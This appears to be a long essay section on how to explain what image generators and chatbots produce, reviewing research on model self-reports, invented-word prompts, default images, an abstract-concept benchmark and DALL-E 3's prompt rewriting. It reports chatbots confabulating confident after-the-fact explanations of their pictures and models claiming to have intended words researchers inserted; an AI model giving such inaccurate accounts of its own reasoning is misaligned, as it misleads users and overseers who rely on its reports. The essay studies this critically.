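Some people hold the opposite view, that a computer does what its programmers tell it to and so there is no mystery. The classic version comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie* (Wiggers, 2025), a lecture on responsible AI at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, opens with her statement that the Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing quoted the statement in 1950 to answer it.

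Image generators do follow steps that programmers wrote, but the numbers inside the network came from training, and no line of Stable Diffusion's code connects "freedom" with birds. Boris Dayma, who built Craiyon, did not design the hairy monster it produces for "crungus". Someone who knows only that the program followed its instructions still doesn't know which captions, pictures or settings led to the monster.

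The claim may be literally right for some features, though. When a language model rewrites prompts, the provider can instruct it to add or avoid certain things, and in that case a person did order what appears in the picture. Whether someone "programmed" a motif therefore needs to be investigated separately for each one.

### How chatbots explain their pictures

Users who can't inspect an image generator can still ask it to explain a picture. In *Ask ChatGPT to generate an image of how you have treated it*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan found the picture "utterly generic" and asked ChatGPT for its rationale. The reply gave a reason for almost everything in the scene. According to the reply, a gentle gesture towards the robot reflected his habit of checking whether the chatbot had lost track of the conversation, and the desk, coffee and notebooks stood for the calm in which he usually worked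 with it. The robot was smiling but clearly artificial, on this account, because he was friendly without treating it as sentient.

Carrigan then told ChatGPT it could be really honest and asked for another picture. The reply described him leaning in with narrowed eyes while a small robot stood among question marks. It said he was demanding and "not being kind in a cuddly way", and that the robot's confused expression was deliberate. He suspected the first explanation was a rationalisation after the fact, though a surprisingly detailed one.

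Carrigan's suspicion is reasonable. ChatGPT had almost the same history of conversations with him for both pictures, and the main change was his invitation to be honest. That invitation alone could have produced a sterner scene, yet in its second explanation ChatGPT attributed the scene to his character. Its remarks about him may well be accurate, since it could draw on his past conversations, but an accurate description of him need not be the reason for the robot's expression. He could have tested this by showing ChatGPT a picture made for somebody else and asking why it had drawn him that way. If the answer had been equally detailed and confident, it would have shown that the detail was not evidence of the cause.

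Carrigan also gave the post to Claude Opus 4.5, which could draw on its own history with him, and asked whether he related to it in a similar way. Claude largely agreed, but this is weak confirmation because it had just read ChatGPT's account. Its reply repeats phrases from that account, including "premature smoothing" and "permanently alert", though Carrigan may use some of these phrases with both chatbots.

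When Android Authority asked ChatGPT about a scene it had made from a blank white image, it called the result "a hallucinated scene rather than a restoration". When pressed, it said the criticism was fair and that it should have reported that there was nothing to recover. The first reply was true, but the writer had uploaded the blank image and already knew this. Neither reply explains why ChatGPT made a picture anyway, or why that picture was disturbing.

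The request itself is more informative. TuttoTech's *ChatGPT e Gemini hanno un bug che genera immagini inquietanti* (2026) reproduces the wording that Kashtanova posted. In it, the user apologises for the photograph's content, calls it "extremely strange", forbids questions and explanatory text, and tells the chatbot to generate an image. The user is therefore asking for something strange and discouraging the one sensible reply, which is to ask where the photograph is. Users could test how much the word "strange" matters by removing it and counting how many of the new images are still disturbing.

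### Why an explanation may come from somewhere else

When a language model writes a prompt and a separate image model draws the picture, it is the language model that explains the picture. It has the conversation, and perhaps the revised prompt and the finished image, but no record of what happened inside the image model during denoising. It can correctly report that its prompt asked for a robot with a book, but if the image model added the book, the language model can only look at the picture and suggest a reason that fits.

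The problem remains when a single model produces both the answer and the explanation. As *What Would Falsify It?* points out, the model produces its explanation in a further computation that starts from the answer already given. That computation might draw on whatever caused the answer, or it might construct a likely story from the answer alone. If researchers know that a change to the input altered the answer, but the explanation leaves it out, they can't tell from the text whether the further computation didn't use that information or used it without mentioning it.

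### How accurately language models report on themselves

Several experiments have compared language models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured behaviour on nine tests, such as whether a model gives in when a user objects, and had each model predict its own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, which still accounts for only about 6% of the variation. When the questions were about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The predictions apparently came from a general idea of how AI assistants behave rather than from any special self-knowledge.

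A model's admission of fault is no better guide to its reasoning. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which answer a teenager had written, then revealed the truth and collected their explanations. Across 603 sessions, the models blamed the text or the set-up in only four explanations. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. Yet when it judged without knowing the answer, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. It may really have relied on stereotypes, but a model can learn from other texts how people admit to bias, so a fluent admission doesn't show that it has examined its own reasoning.

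In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can ever report its internal activity by changing that activity and checking whether the model reported the change. He recorded a Claude model's activity when it was asked to talk about each of 50 random words, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for each concept. He told the model that he might inject thoughts into it, added a pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to answer yes and name the concept, without writing the word before it reported the injection.

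At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" is a poor explanation. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey cautions that the model may have made up further details, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". Ordinary users ask without preparing the model. When Lindsey did the same, asking only whether it was experiencing anything unusual and not explaining injection, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

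Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to Carrigan's exchange. He inserted the unsuitable word "bread" into the model's reply and asked about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident, but if he had injected the pattern for bread at an earlier point, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its internal activity and not just on rereading the text. But when it accepted the word, it was claiming to have intended a word that Lindsey had chosen.

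Singh and colleagues object that a model might pass the injection test by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that anyone has altered its activity. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection on those trials too, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. This may not hold for Claude, which they couldn't test in the same way.

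They also re-examined a test in which a fact the model has learned conflicts with a false statement in the prompt. The model sorts these conflicts into three groups, according to which of the two is stronger in its internal activity. On one version, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The classifier had more examples to learn from, but it had no access to that activity, so a correct answer on this test doesn't require a model to examine its own activity.

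Results from other open models are mixed. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen-32B's answers carried information about which concept researchers had injected, but only under some prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect that something was wrong but often made up what it was. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that none of eight models could reliably report whether researchers had changed its computation. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered that nothing had changed in all 190 trials, although researchers had made a change in 94 of them. Its stated confidence still carried some information about the change. Given one correct and one incorrect report, the correct one had the higher confidence about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

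Training can make models' self-reports more accurate. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences, but did not train them to describe those preferences. After enough training, some models could describe them accurately. The researchers then estimated which internal parts contributed to the choices and which to the descriptions. The two sets were more alike in models whose descriptions were accurate. An explanation needs this kind of evidence because it connects the report to what produced the decision, but so far it comes from a small artificial task.

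*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) recommends treating self-reports as advice to verify, even when models have been trained to give them, and warns that an unreliable report can be worse than none. A model's explanation of a picture can at least suggest what to test, such as whether the gentle gesture in Carrigan's first picture appears less often when ChatGPT has no access to his history.

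## Experiments that change the prompt

Comparing Carrigan's pictures with and without his chat history would be an experiment on the input, in which the tester changes one thing the system receives and keeps the rest the same. Researchers have run larger experiments of this kind, some on closed commercial systems, by changing the prompt itself.

### Gibberish that DALL-E 2 wrote itself

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image model, usually drew meaningless strings of letters when a prompt called for text in the picture. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, used some of these strings as prompts. They copied the first two from a picture generated with the prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Repeating the farmers prompt gave them "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons",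 which produced bugs and pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest.

The two researchers suggested that DALL-E 2 had developed a hidden vocabulary. If so, the strings should behave like words in a sentence. To test this, the researchers put "eating" between the bird string and the bug string. Some, but not all, of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. When they asked for the bird string in different styles, the pictures still showed things that fly, though sometimes these were insects.

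The evidence is weak because of how the researchers found the strings. They tried various prompts, picked out parts of the text in the pictures, and tested which parts gave consistent pictures. They say that robust strings are hard to find. As with Swanson's many odd prompts, a few strings could have given similar pictures by chance, so a reader needs to know how many failed. A better test would take every string from a set of pictures, generate new images from each, and have people who don't know where the strings came from match the images to the original prompts.

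The research analyst Benjamin Hilton objected that the strings lost their supposed meaning in longer prompts. VICE's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* reports that adding "3D render" to the bug string gave him undersea creatures and rocks. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reports that adding "cartoons" gave him grandmothers. An ordinary word for bugs would still produce bugs after both changes. Hilton's best guess was random chance, although he allowed that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like a scientific name for a bird or bug. His examples mainly weaken the case for the bug string, which Daras and Dimakis had themselves described as less reliable than the bird string.

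The AI Weirdness blog post *Reading tea leaves* added a comparison that the original work lacked. Its writer prompted DALL-E 2 with "wltlttf", a garbled string from a much older program, and this also produced a crisp, identifiable set of images. Because a string from elsewhere can produce consistent pictures, consistency is no evidence that a string belongs to a private vocabulary. A link between the new pictures and the picture the string came from would count as evidence of one.

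The blog's results on that point were mixed. Three strings from a picture of marshmallow shapes in a breakfast cereal produced mostly pictures of food when used as prompts. The string "cnlomeno" labelled a snail in a picture of "common mammals", but as a prompt it produced food in bowls and grand buildings. "Callmas", the label on a pigeon, produced snails, pinecones and walnuts. The writer guessed that the gibberish was not random but called the experiments "anything but systematic".

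### How fragments could produce a consistent picture

A more ordinary explanation starts with how the text encoder splits words. CLIP's developers built its list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text until the list is full. Rare and invented words therefore stay in pieces.

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) suggests that a made-up prompt containing "Apoploe" produces birds because the word shares its opening pieces with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of the swift and weaver families. If CLIP's training captions for bird photographs contained those pieces, the embedding of "Apoploe" may lie close to that of "bird". Guidance would then push every picture towards birds, whatever the starting noise. Daras and Dimakis had already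 conjectured that the prompt's embedding is close to that of "bird", and anyone with access to the encoder could measure the distance.

Millière also tested the idea in reverse by building words to produce a chosen picture. He joined pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds (uccelli, oiseaux, Vögel and pájaros) to make "uccoisegeljaros". Hardly anyone would recognise the word, but DALL-E 2 drew birds. This is stronger evidence than the explanation of "Apoploe", because Millière decided what the picture should show before he generated it. Similar words for rabbits, cliffs and aeroplanes also gave consistent pictures, although he shows samples without reporting how often each word worked.

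The exact pieces may matter less than this suggests. "Voiscellpajaraux" is made from the same four words, cut in different places without regard to CLIP's tokens, and DALL-E 2 still drew birds. DALL-E Mini, which had different training data and split words differently, drew houses. Given "farpapmaripterling", made from words for butterfly, DALL-E 2 drew butterflies and DALL-E Mini drew mushrooms. Both drew butterflies for "maripofarterling".

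Some invented words worked without containing any meaningful piece of a real one. "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village, and imitation Latin species names produced living things in more than one model. Millière therefore distinguishes the effect of particular fragments from that of a word's general resemblance to a class of words. He suggests that resemblance may explain DALL-E Mini's houses, since "voiscellpajaraux" looks French and so did the buildings. That is possible, but unless someone predicts the picture beforehand, either result can be explained afterwards, birds by the word's fragments and French houses by its resemblance to French.

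The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* says tokens are an important factor but not a complete explanation. It notes that removing single characters from a gibberish word changes the pictures in very specific ways. This may still fit the token account, because losing one letter can change how the program splits the whole word into tokens.

The same reasoning might explain the Crungus, the monster that Craiyon kept drawing when given the invented word "crungus". If Craiyon split the word into "cr", "ung" and "us", the "us" might push the picture towards a living creature, because many Latin species names end that way. "Ung" occurs in "dungeon" and "fungus", and "cr" in "creepy" and "creature". No single piece means "monster", but together they might bring the word's embedding close to those of captions for fantasy art, and Craiyon would then draw a monster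 each time.

This explanation is unproven. The split is only an illustration, and the program may divide the word differently. One could just as well have predicted a mushroom from the same fragments.

### Words that sound sharp or round

A word might also affect the picture through its sound. Most people asked to match the names "kiki" and "bouba" to a spiky shape and a round one call the spiky shape "kiki". Psychologists call such links between sound and meaning sound symbolism. An image generator receives only written text, but spelling reflects sound, so a model could have learned the pattern from captions.

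In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion associate certain speech sounds with sharp or round shapes. They built "sharp" words from the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x and the vowels e and i, and "round" words from the consonants b, d, g, m, n and l and the vowels o and u. Both kinds could also contain the vowel a. Every word had three syllables, with the last repeating the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". They inserted the resulting 324 words of each kind into prompts such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object".

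To score the pictures without relying on human judgment, they used CLIP, which turns both texts and images into embeddings of 1,024 numbers. They added up the embeddings of ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and subtracted those of ten such as "round" and "plump". They scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction *d* that runs from round to sharp. A picture's score is the dot product *v* · *d*, where *v* is the picture's embedding, also scaled to length 1. A higher score means the picture is closer to the sharp end.

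Alper and Averbuch-Elor then checked whether pictures for sharp words scored higher than pictures for round words, and reported strong evidence that they did. The text embeddings alone showed the same pattern. A weakness of the method is that a CLIP-family encoder also steers Stable Diffusion, so an association inside CLIP could affect both the picture and its score. They partly addressed this by asking people to work out which invented word had produced each picture.

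Later tests have made the finding look narrower. *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) reports that Iida and Funakura (2024) repeated the experiment in Japanese and found no such effect in Japanese models. This is surprising, because in a study of people, Japanese speakers showed the effect more strongly than speakers of 25 other languages. But Japanese has words such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby) and "puyo-puyo" (fat), in which p goes with roundness, so the models may have learned which letters occur in a particular language's words for round and sharp things rather than a general link between sounds and shapes.

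Kouwenhoven and colleagues also gave two versions of CLIP a test resembling the experiments on people. They used pairs of drawings that differ only in whether the lines are curved or jagged. For each drawing, they took the label to which CLIP gave the highest probability, and they counted a pair as a success only if both labels fit. With real English adjectives, the models succeeded roughly 80% of the time. With invented words, they did not succeed consistently with any of the ten prompt wordings, and one version tended towards round shapes. A second method, which maps the parts of an image that CLIP relies on when matching it to a word, also failed to show the effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) had already found only limited evidence of the effect across four models, though CLIP and GPT-4o agreed with people to some extent.

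These results don't strictly contradict the 2023 experiment. A slight bias towards spikiness could show up in an average over hundreds of words and still be too weak to decide individual pairs. The later tests also measure how models match existing drawings to words, not what a generator draws. But if the effect is that weak, sound can explain at most a general tendency in shape, not why one word keeps producing the same creature.

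### Default images in Midjourney

Researchers who study invented words look for strings that produce something specific. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues instead looked for images that Midjourney produces from many unrelated strings. They presented their paper, *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), at CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

They began by looking for prompts that would trigger default images. Words with several meanings rarely did. Random characters, misheard lyrics and abstract phrases such as "absolute ownership" often did, but the researchers set these aside because they wanted prompts that someone might type in the hope of getting a useful picture. They settled on 130 prompts of six types:

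- names, such as "Kirk Kirkson"
- altered words, such as "Greagoft"
- web addresses
- words in Finnish and Tagalog
- "glitch tokens", odd strings known for causing strange behaviour in language models
- short letter combinations, such as "bcd"

They also looked the prompts up in a search tool covering more than 5.8 billion captioned images and preferred prompts that were missing or rare.

Midjourney returned four pictures for each prompt, 520 in all. The researchers used version 6.1, set the controls for style and surprise to zero, and gave every run the same seed. Two of them sorted the pictures by eye and agreed on ten default images. One, called "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird where a hat would be. Others include dreamlike scenes and a solitary woman in front of a landscape. One prompt could produce several default images, and many prompts produced the same one. This pattern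 is unlike a vocabulary in which each word has its own meaning.

Five smaller experiments, or ablations, changed one condition at a time:

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Seed | Different default images, which shared only some motifs |
| Style words, such as "in the style of cubism" | The look changed, but the motif stayed |
| Longer prompt with familiar words | Midjourney drew the familiar words, and the default image disappeared |
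| Several trigger words together | Two still gave default images; all 20 from one set rarely did |
| Model version | 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar pictures; 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones with similar motifs |

The seed result matters most for interpreting the others. If a prompt gives the model almost no direction, the starting noise determines most of the picture, so two such prompts with the same noise will produce much the same image. The strong resemblance between the Lady-Birdheads may therefore be due in large part to the fixed seed. Simonen and colleagues say that a fixed seed is the best way to produce default images, and that a viewer might not connect the pictures made with different seeds. Motifs that recur across seeds, such as portraits of women merged with birds or plants, are better evidence of a tendency in the model.

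Ordinary users mostly get random seeds, so the researchers also examined 757,728 pictures that Midjourney made on its public Discord channels between July 2022 and March 2025. These came from 189,432 prompts of at most 25 characters. A program grouped pictures with nearly identical CLIP embeddings, then discarded every group in which one word appeared in at least half the prompts or the prompts were close in meaning. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, about 4.8% of the total.

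Simonen and colleagues point out that this figure depends on the short prompts and the chosen thresholds, so it is not the rate of default images on Midjourney. The groups are also only candidates. The program that compared meanings works best on English, but a language detector identified fewer than half of the prompts as English. A French and an Italian prompt for the same animal might have been treated as unrelated. The median group contained only five pictures, and in a collection this large some portraits will look alike by coincidence. Still, some motifs appeared repeatedly, including floating towns and a person walking up an endless staircase. The ten default images from the first experiment did not appear, which the researchers attribute to the random seeds.

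They also asked 48 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how satisfied they would be with each of four pictures as a response to the prompt shown. For two of the pictures, the researchers had replaced part of the prompt with a made-up word before generating the image, without telling the raters. The picture missing a raven on a woman's head averaged 4.9, and the one missing leaves and flowers averaged 2.6. A picture made from its unaltered prompt averaged 4.6, and a default image averaged 2.4.

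Each condition had only one picture, so we can't tell from the ratings how much was due to a missing word and how much to the picture's attractiveness. But the picture without its raven was rated at least as highly as the accurate one. Simonen and colleagues say it looked almost as if a raven could be there. Users may often fail to notice that a generator has ignored part of their request, particularly when the familiar words around that part suggest much the same scene.

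Simonen and colleagues infer that Midjourney defaults to familiar visual material when a prompt contains terms outside its training data. They compare the latent space to a landscape where known concepts are hills and default images come from the plains between them. They expect newer models to produce fewer default images as their vocabulary grows, but they did not measure how the rate changed between versions.

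Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The search tool does not cover Midjourney's training data, which is secret, but the prompts included www.facebook.com and www.youtube.com, which almost certainly appeared in that data. "Absolute ownership" consists of two common English words. Elsewhere the researchers suggest a broader cause, that terms may not evoke strong imagery, and this fits these cases better. Telling the two explanations apart would require an open model with public training data. Researchers could then compare words that are equally common in captions but differ in how similar their pictures are.

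### An abstract idea and nothing else

Most tests of image generators check whether they follow the prompt. If the prompt asks for a soldier guarding a sleeping friend, a judge can check the image for the soldier, the friend and the guarding. If it asks only for "loyalty", the system must supply the scene. ACVA-Bench, the set of 150 Chinese words that the bird for "freedom" comes from, measures how well generators do this. Its prompt named the concept, asked for an image that expressed it and forbade written text, but gave no object, scene or metaphor.

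A judge therefore can't work from a list of objects. Wang and colleagues broke each word's definition from Chinese dictionaries into conditions that a viewer could check in a picture. A language model drafted questions about these conditions, and seven linguistics graduate students corrected and weighted them. For "loyalty", the questions include whether the picture shows a lasting relationship, and whether one party keeps supporting the other instead of just standing nearby. Many different scenes could meet these conditions.

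An AI judge then rated each condition as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partly shown) or 1 (fully shown). The score is the weighted average

S = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where r is the rating and w the weight. Suppose a word has three questions with weights 3, 2 and 1, and a picture gets 1, 0.5 and 0. Its score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 0.67, just above the pass mark of 0.6. The exact weights made little difference, since all six models kept the same rank when every question counted equally.

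Each model produced 450 pictures. The table below shows their scores, the number of words for which a model's three pictures varied little in both look and metaphor, and how often a second AI judge picked the right word from a related pair.

| Model | Mean score | Passed | Words with little variation (of 150) | Right word picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.874 | 90.4% | 112 | 82.1% |
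| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 0.781 | 79.6% | 49 | 83.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 0.556 | 53.6% | 65 | 76.1% |
| GLM-Image | 0.531 | 48.7% | 19 | 83.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.170 | 12.7% | 26 | 90.6% |
| NextStep-1.1 | 0.155 | 10.2% | 37 | 72.8% |

The gaps in mean score between Qwen-Image-2.0 and GLM-Image, and between Qwen-Image and NextStep-1.1, are small enough to be due to chance, while the other gaps are too large for that. The judge and two of the generators are from the Qwen family, but those generators came third and fifth, so there is no obvious sign of bias towards them.

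Models had the most trouble with words about communication between people, such as "criticism" and "explanation". They averaged 0.364 on these words, compared with 0.641 on words about space, time, quantity and physical properties. GPT-Image-2 dropped only from 0.91 to 0.83, but Qwen-Image-2.0 fell from 0.71 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues think spatial words are easier because a picture has spatial structure of its own.

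The best model, GPT-Image-2, typically failed by repeating itself. For "marriage", it drew wedding rings and hearts every time, which is correct but leaves out things like shared daily life. Across the six models, those with higher mean scores produced less visually varied images (correlation -0.886). Six models is a small sample, and the correlation across individual words and models was much weaker (-0.286). Perhaps training a model to make recognisable pictures also makes it prefer the best-known symbol, though the benchmark can't show this.

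The measures can give very different results for the same model. Only about one in eight of Qwen-Image's pictures passed, but the judge matched them to the right word more often than any other model's. A picture can fail to express a definition and still contain a clue that favours one of two words, such as a wedding dress when the choice is between "marriage" and "family". A picture that included the word itself, despite the ban on text, would also be easy to match, so it would help to know how many did.

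Leaving out the description does not fully isolate the ability to visualise an idea. A model that fails on "excuse" might also fail when the prompt describes a boy telling his teacher that the dog ate his homework, in which case the problem would be drawing the scene rather than choosing one. The model might also not recognise the Chinese word. Running each model on the bare word, a translation and a full description of a suitable scene would separate these possibilities.

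### Comparing models with people

A low score for "disagreement" would mean something different if people couldn't draw it either. ACVA-Bench makes this comparison only indirectly, using earlier ratings of how easily people form a mental image of each word. Words that people found easier to imagine tended to score slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.215. For emotion words, the correlation was practically zero, at 0.011. Having a mental image of sadness may not help much in making a picture that others would read as sadness rather than tiredness or boredom.

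Wang and colleagues cite several studies that involve people more directly. In *AbsVis*, Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2025) compared how people and vision-language models, which take images as well as text, prefer abstract concepts to be depicted. Cerini, Bondielli and Lenci (2024) collected situations that people and language models had produced for abstract words, and used them to find matching images. Both studies concern the choice of a depiction, and neither tests whether an image generator can produce one when given only the abstract word.

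A direct comparison would give people the same 150 words and have them sketch or describe a picture for each. The same judges would score the people's and the generator's pictures without knowing which were which. The comparison should also count repetition. If most people also draw a bird for "freedom", the bird reflects a shared convention, and a generator that draws it has learned that convention. However, it would be better to compare GPT-Image-2 with one person who drew a bird three times in a row than with three strangers who each drew one.

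### What changing the prompt can't reveal

Changing a prompt can show what causes an image to appear, if the tester holds everything else fixed and repeats the comparison often enough. If ravens appear when the prompt contains "raven" and disappear when "Greagoft" replaces it, the word "raven" helped produce them. In this sense, Simonen and colleagues found triggers for default images, and Millière found ways to build triggers for birds. Neither result requires knowing how the system works internally.

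These results could have quite different causes, though. Lady-Birdhead might appear because the embeddings of unfamiliar words are so uninformative that the guidance has little effect. Or those embeddings might all lie near the embedding for some kind of surreal portrait, so that the guidance pushes strongly towards it. Simonen and colleagues acknowledge that they also can't rule out prompt rewriting or an effect of Midjourney's sampling.

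More prompts could make one of these explanations more likely. For instance, if the guidance has little effect on the picture, changing its strength should change Lady-Birdhead very little, but if it pushes strongly towards a surreal portrait, that effect should become more obvious at higher settings. Users who can only type prompts can't run this test, because it requires adjusting the guidance and switching off any prompt rewriting.

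## Experiments that change the system around the image model

Most users can't remove the hidden steps in a commercial service, but they can sometimes ask it to skip one. Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, did this with DALL-E 3, an earlier OpenAI image model that ChatGPT used. Before DALL-E 3 drew anything, the language model GPT-4 rewrote the user's short request as a longer description. They examined how the system depicted dairy and pig farms, and whether the rewriting affected the result.

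### Farms with and without prompt rewriting

"A dairy farm" is an underspecified request because it doesn't specify whether the cows are in a field or a building. For each animal, Sheng and colleagues asked for a farm, a "typical" farm, and an image that accurately represents what most such farms look like. They made each request without naming a country, then with each of three countries. They then repeated all of these requests with an added instruction from OpenAI's developer documentation to add no detail and use the prompt as it stands. They generated 100 images from each of the resulting 48 prompts, 4,800 in all, using a separate call for each image so that earlier requests couldn't influence later ones.

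OpenAI warns that the added sentence doesn't always work, so the researchers also recorded the revised prompts. The table shows the results for requests that named no country.

| Request | Dairy, usual rewriting | Dairy, sentence added | Pigs, usual rewriting | Pigs, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% on pasture | 60% indoors | 99% outdoors | 96% indoors |
| "Typical" | 100% on pasture | 56% indoors | 99% outdoors | 82% indoors |
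| "Reality" | 94% on pasture | 77% on pasture (rewriting continued) | 91% outdoors | 81% outdoors (rewriting continued) |

The 94% in the headline of IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* therefore applies only to requests that asked for reality. When the request was simply for a dairy farm, every image showed pasture.

The grass came from the revised prompts. One revision of "A dairy farm" describes "a vast field of lush, green grass under a clear blue sky" with healthy cows grazing. *Guest speaker Sky Sheng*, in the newsletter visst, gives an example from a talk by Sheng in which the user had asked for the reality of most dairy farms. GPT-4 turned this into "a typical dairy farm landscape during the daytime", with Holstein cows in a wide open field and a red barn with white trim. Before the image model received the prompt, GPT-4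 had set the scene outdoors by using the word "landscape" and had dropped the request to show what most farms look like.

### Why the comparison identifies a cause

In an earlier paper, Hagendorff and colleagues had predicted that image generators would draw idyllic farms, because the image collections used to train them mostly show farm animals outdoors. The prediction was reasonable, and DALL-E 3's pictures fit it. But when the same image model received the prompt "A pig farm" without any rewriting, it nearly always drew pigs behind metal railings on concrete floors. A general inability to draw modern farms therefore can't explain the fields in DALL-E 3's pictures.

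The pictures probably changed because GPT-4 stopped rewriting the prompt, although the added sentence talks about testing a tool, and such language may itself lead to barer, more industrial pictures. Where the sentence stopped the rewriting, the prompt that came back was just the original phrase, such as "A typical dairy farm", so the image model apparently never received the sentence. In the requests for reality, the sentence made the revisions simpler but didn't stop them, and most of the pictures still showed animals outdoors. This argument assumes that the field OpenAI returns accurately records what the image model received.

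With 100 images per prompt, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% of dairy pictures that showed cows indoors is 50% to 70%, whereas with the usual rewriting, every picture showed cows on pasture.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, proposed a category for every image, and Sheng checked them all and corrected 4.8%. The sorting rule favoured pasture, because a picture counted as pasture if even one cow stood on grass, but as indoors only if every visible animal was inside. The researchers applied the same rule with and without rewriting, so it can't account for the difference between the two. They left out the 8.4% of images that fitted neither category.

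Rewriting also does not explain everything unrealistic in the pictures. Even the indoor scenes showed clean, healthy animals, and the pigs had curly tails, which farmers in rich countries usually remove soon after birth. Those tails appeared when the image model received only a few plain words, so they must come from the model or its training.

### Pictures and real farms

With the usual rewriting, 90% to 100% of the dairy pictures were pastoral whichever country the request named. When the added sentence stopped the rewriting, the countries differed:

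| Country | Pasture, plain request | Pasture, "typical" request | Access to pasture on real farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 10% | Under 3% of lactating cows |
| Germany | 6% | 15% | 50% in 2012, with 5% projected for 2025 |
| New Zealand | 29% | 57% | 99% |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that DALL-E 3 has knowledge of modern farming and that rewriting the prompts erases it. The American figures fit this well. For New Zealand, though, the rewritten prompts gave more accurate pictures, and the image model on its own put far too many cows indoors. The model may just tend to draw indoor farms, which happens to be right for the United States. The country's name shifts the pictures in the right direction, but the evidence for this comes mainly from New Zealand. The difference between 4% and 6% in samples of 100 could easily be chance.

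Without prompt rewriting, plain requests produced pictures that somewhat understated how industrial pig farming is. Pigs were indoors in 95% of the American pictures, 84% of the Spanish and 76% of the Australian, while the real shares of pigs kept indoors are 98–99%, 94.9% and about 90%.

### What the farms can't tell us about intent

Sheng and colleagues call the pastoral images disinformation, which they define as deliberately spreading false information, but their experiment doesn't show that OpenAI acted deliberately. It identifies the step that added the fields, but OpenAI has not published its full rules for that step, and elsewhere the researchers say they can only speculate about the reason. They suggest that OpenAI may have classed common farming practices as harm to animals, or judged them too disturbing for the public. They also show examples of ChatGPT refusing to draw such practices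 because it treated them as sensitive.

It is equally possible that nobody at OpenAI thought about farms. A language model asked to add detail to "A dairy farm" may write about green fields because people usually describe farms that way. OpenAI has published one of the instructions it used for rewriting, so researchers could give GPT-4 that instruction and a list of farm requests. If GPT-4 still wrote about pasture, a hidden rule about animals would not be needed to explain it.

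Companies sometimes introduce biases by accident. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that its filters for explicit training images had caught a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and that loosening the filters reduced a bias against generating women. In other cases, an instruction is the more likely explanation. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained, in *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, that prompt rewriting had added several ethnicities to a scene from the developer's own childhood. This is one person's report, but it matches OpenAI's stated aim of showing people with a range of skin tones, whereas no published rule of this kind covers cows.

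Automatic prompt rewriting can make an image system perform worse. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran an online experiment with 1,891 participants. In it, DALL-E 3 did better than the older DALL-E 2, but automatic rewriting cut its advantage by nearly 58%.

### Why the result may not hold for later systems

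ChatGPT no longer uses DALL-E 3 by default. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o's image generation on 10 April 2025. Images 2.6 has followed since. A newer system may have different rewriting rules, a language model that writes about different things, or an image model that draws pasture without help. Sheng and colleagues also used OpenAI's developer access, where the steps may differ from those in the ChatGPT app.

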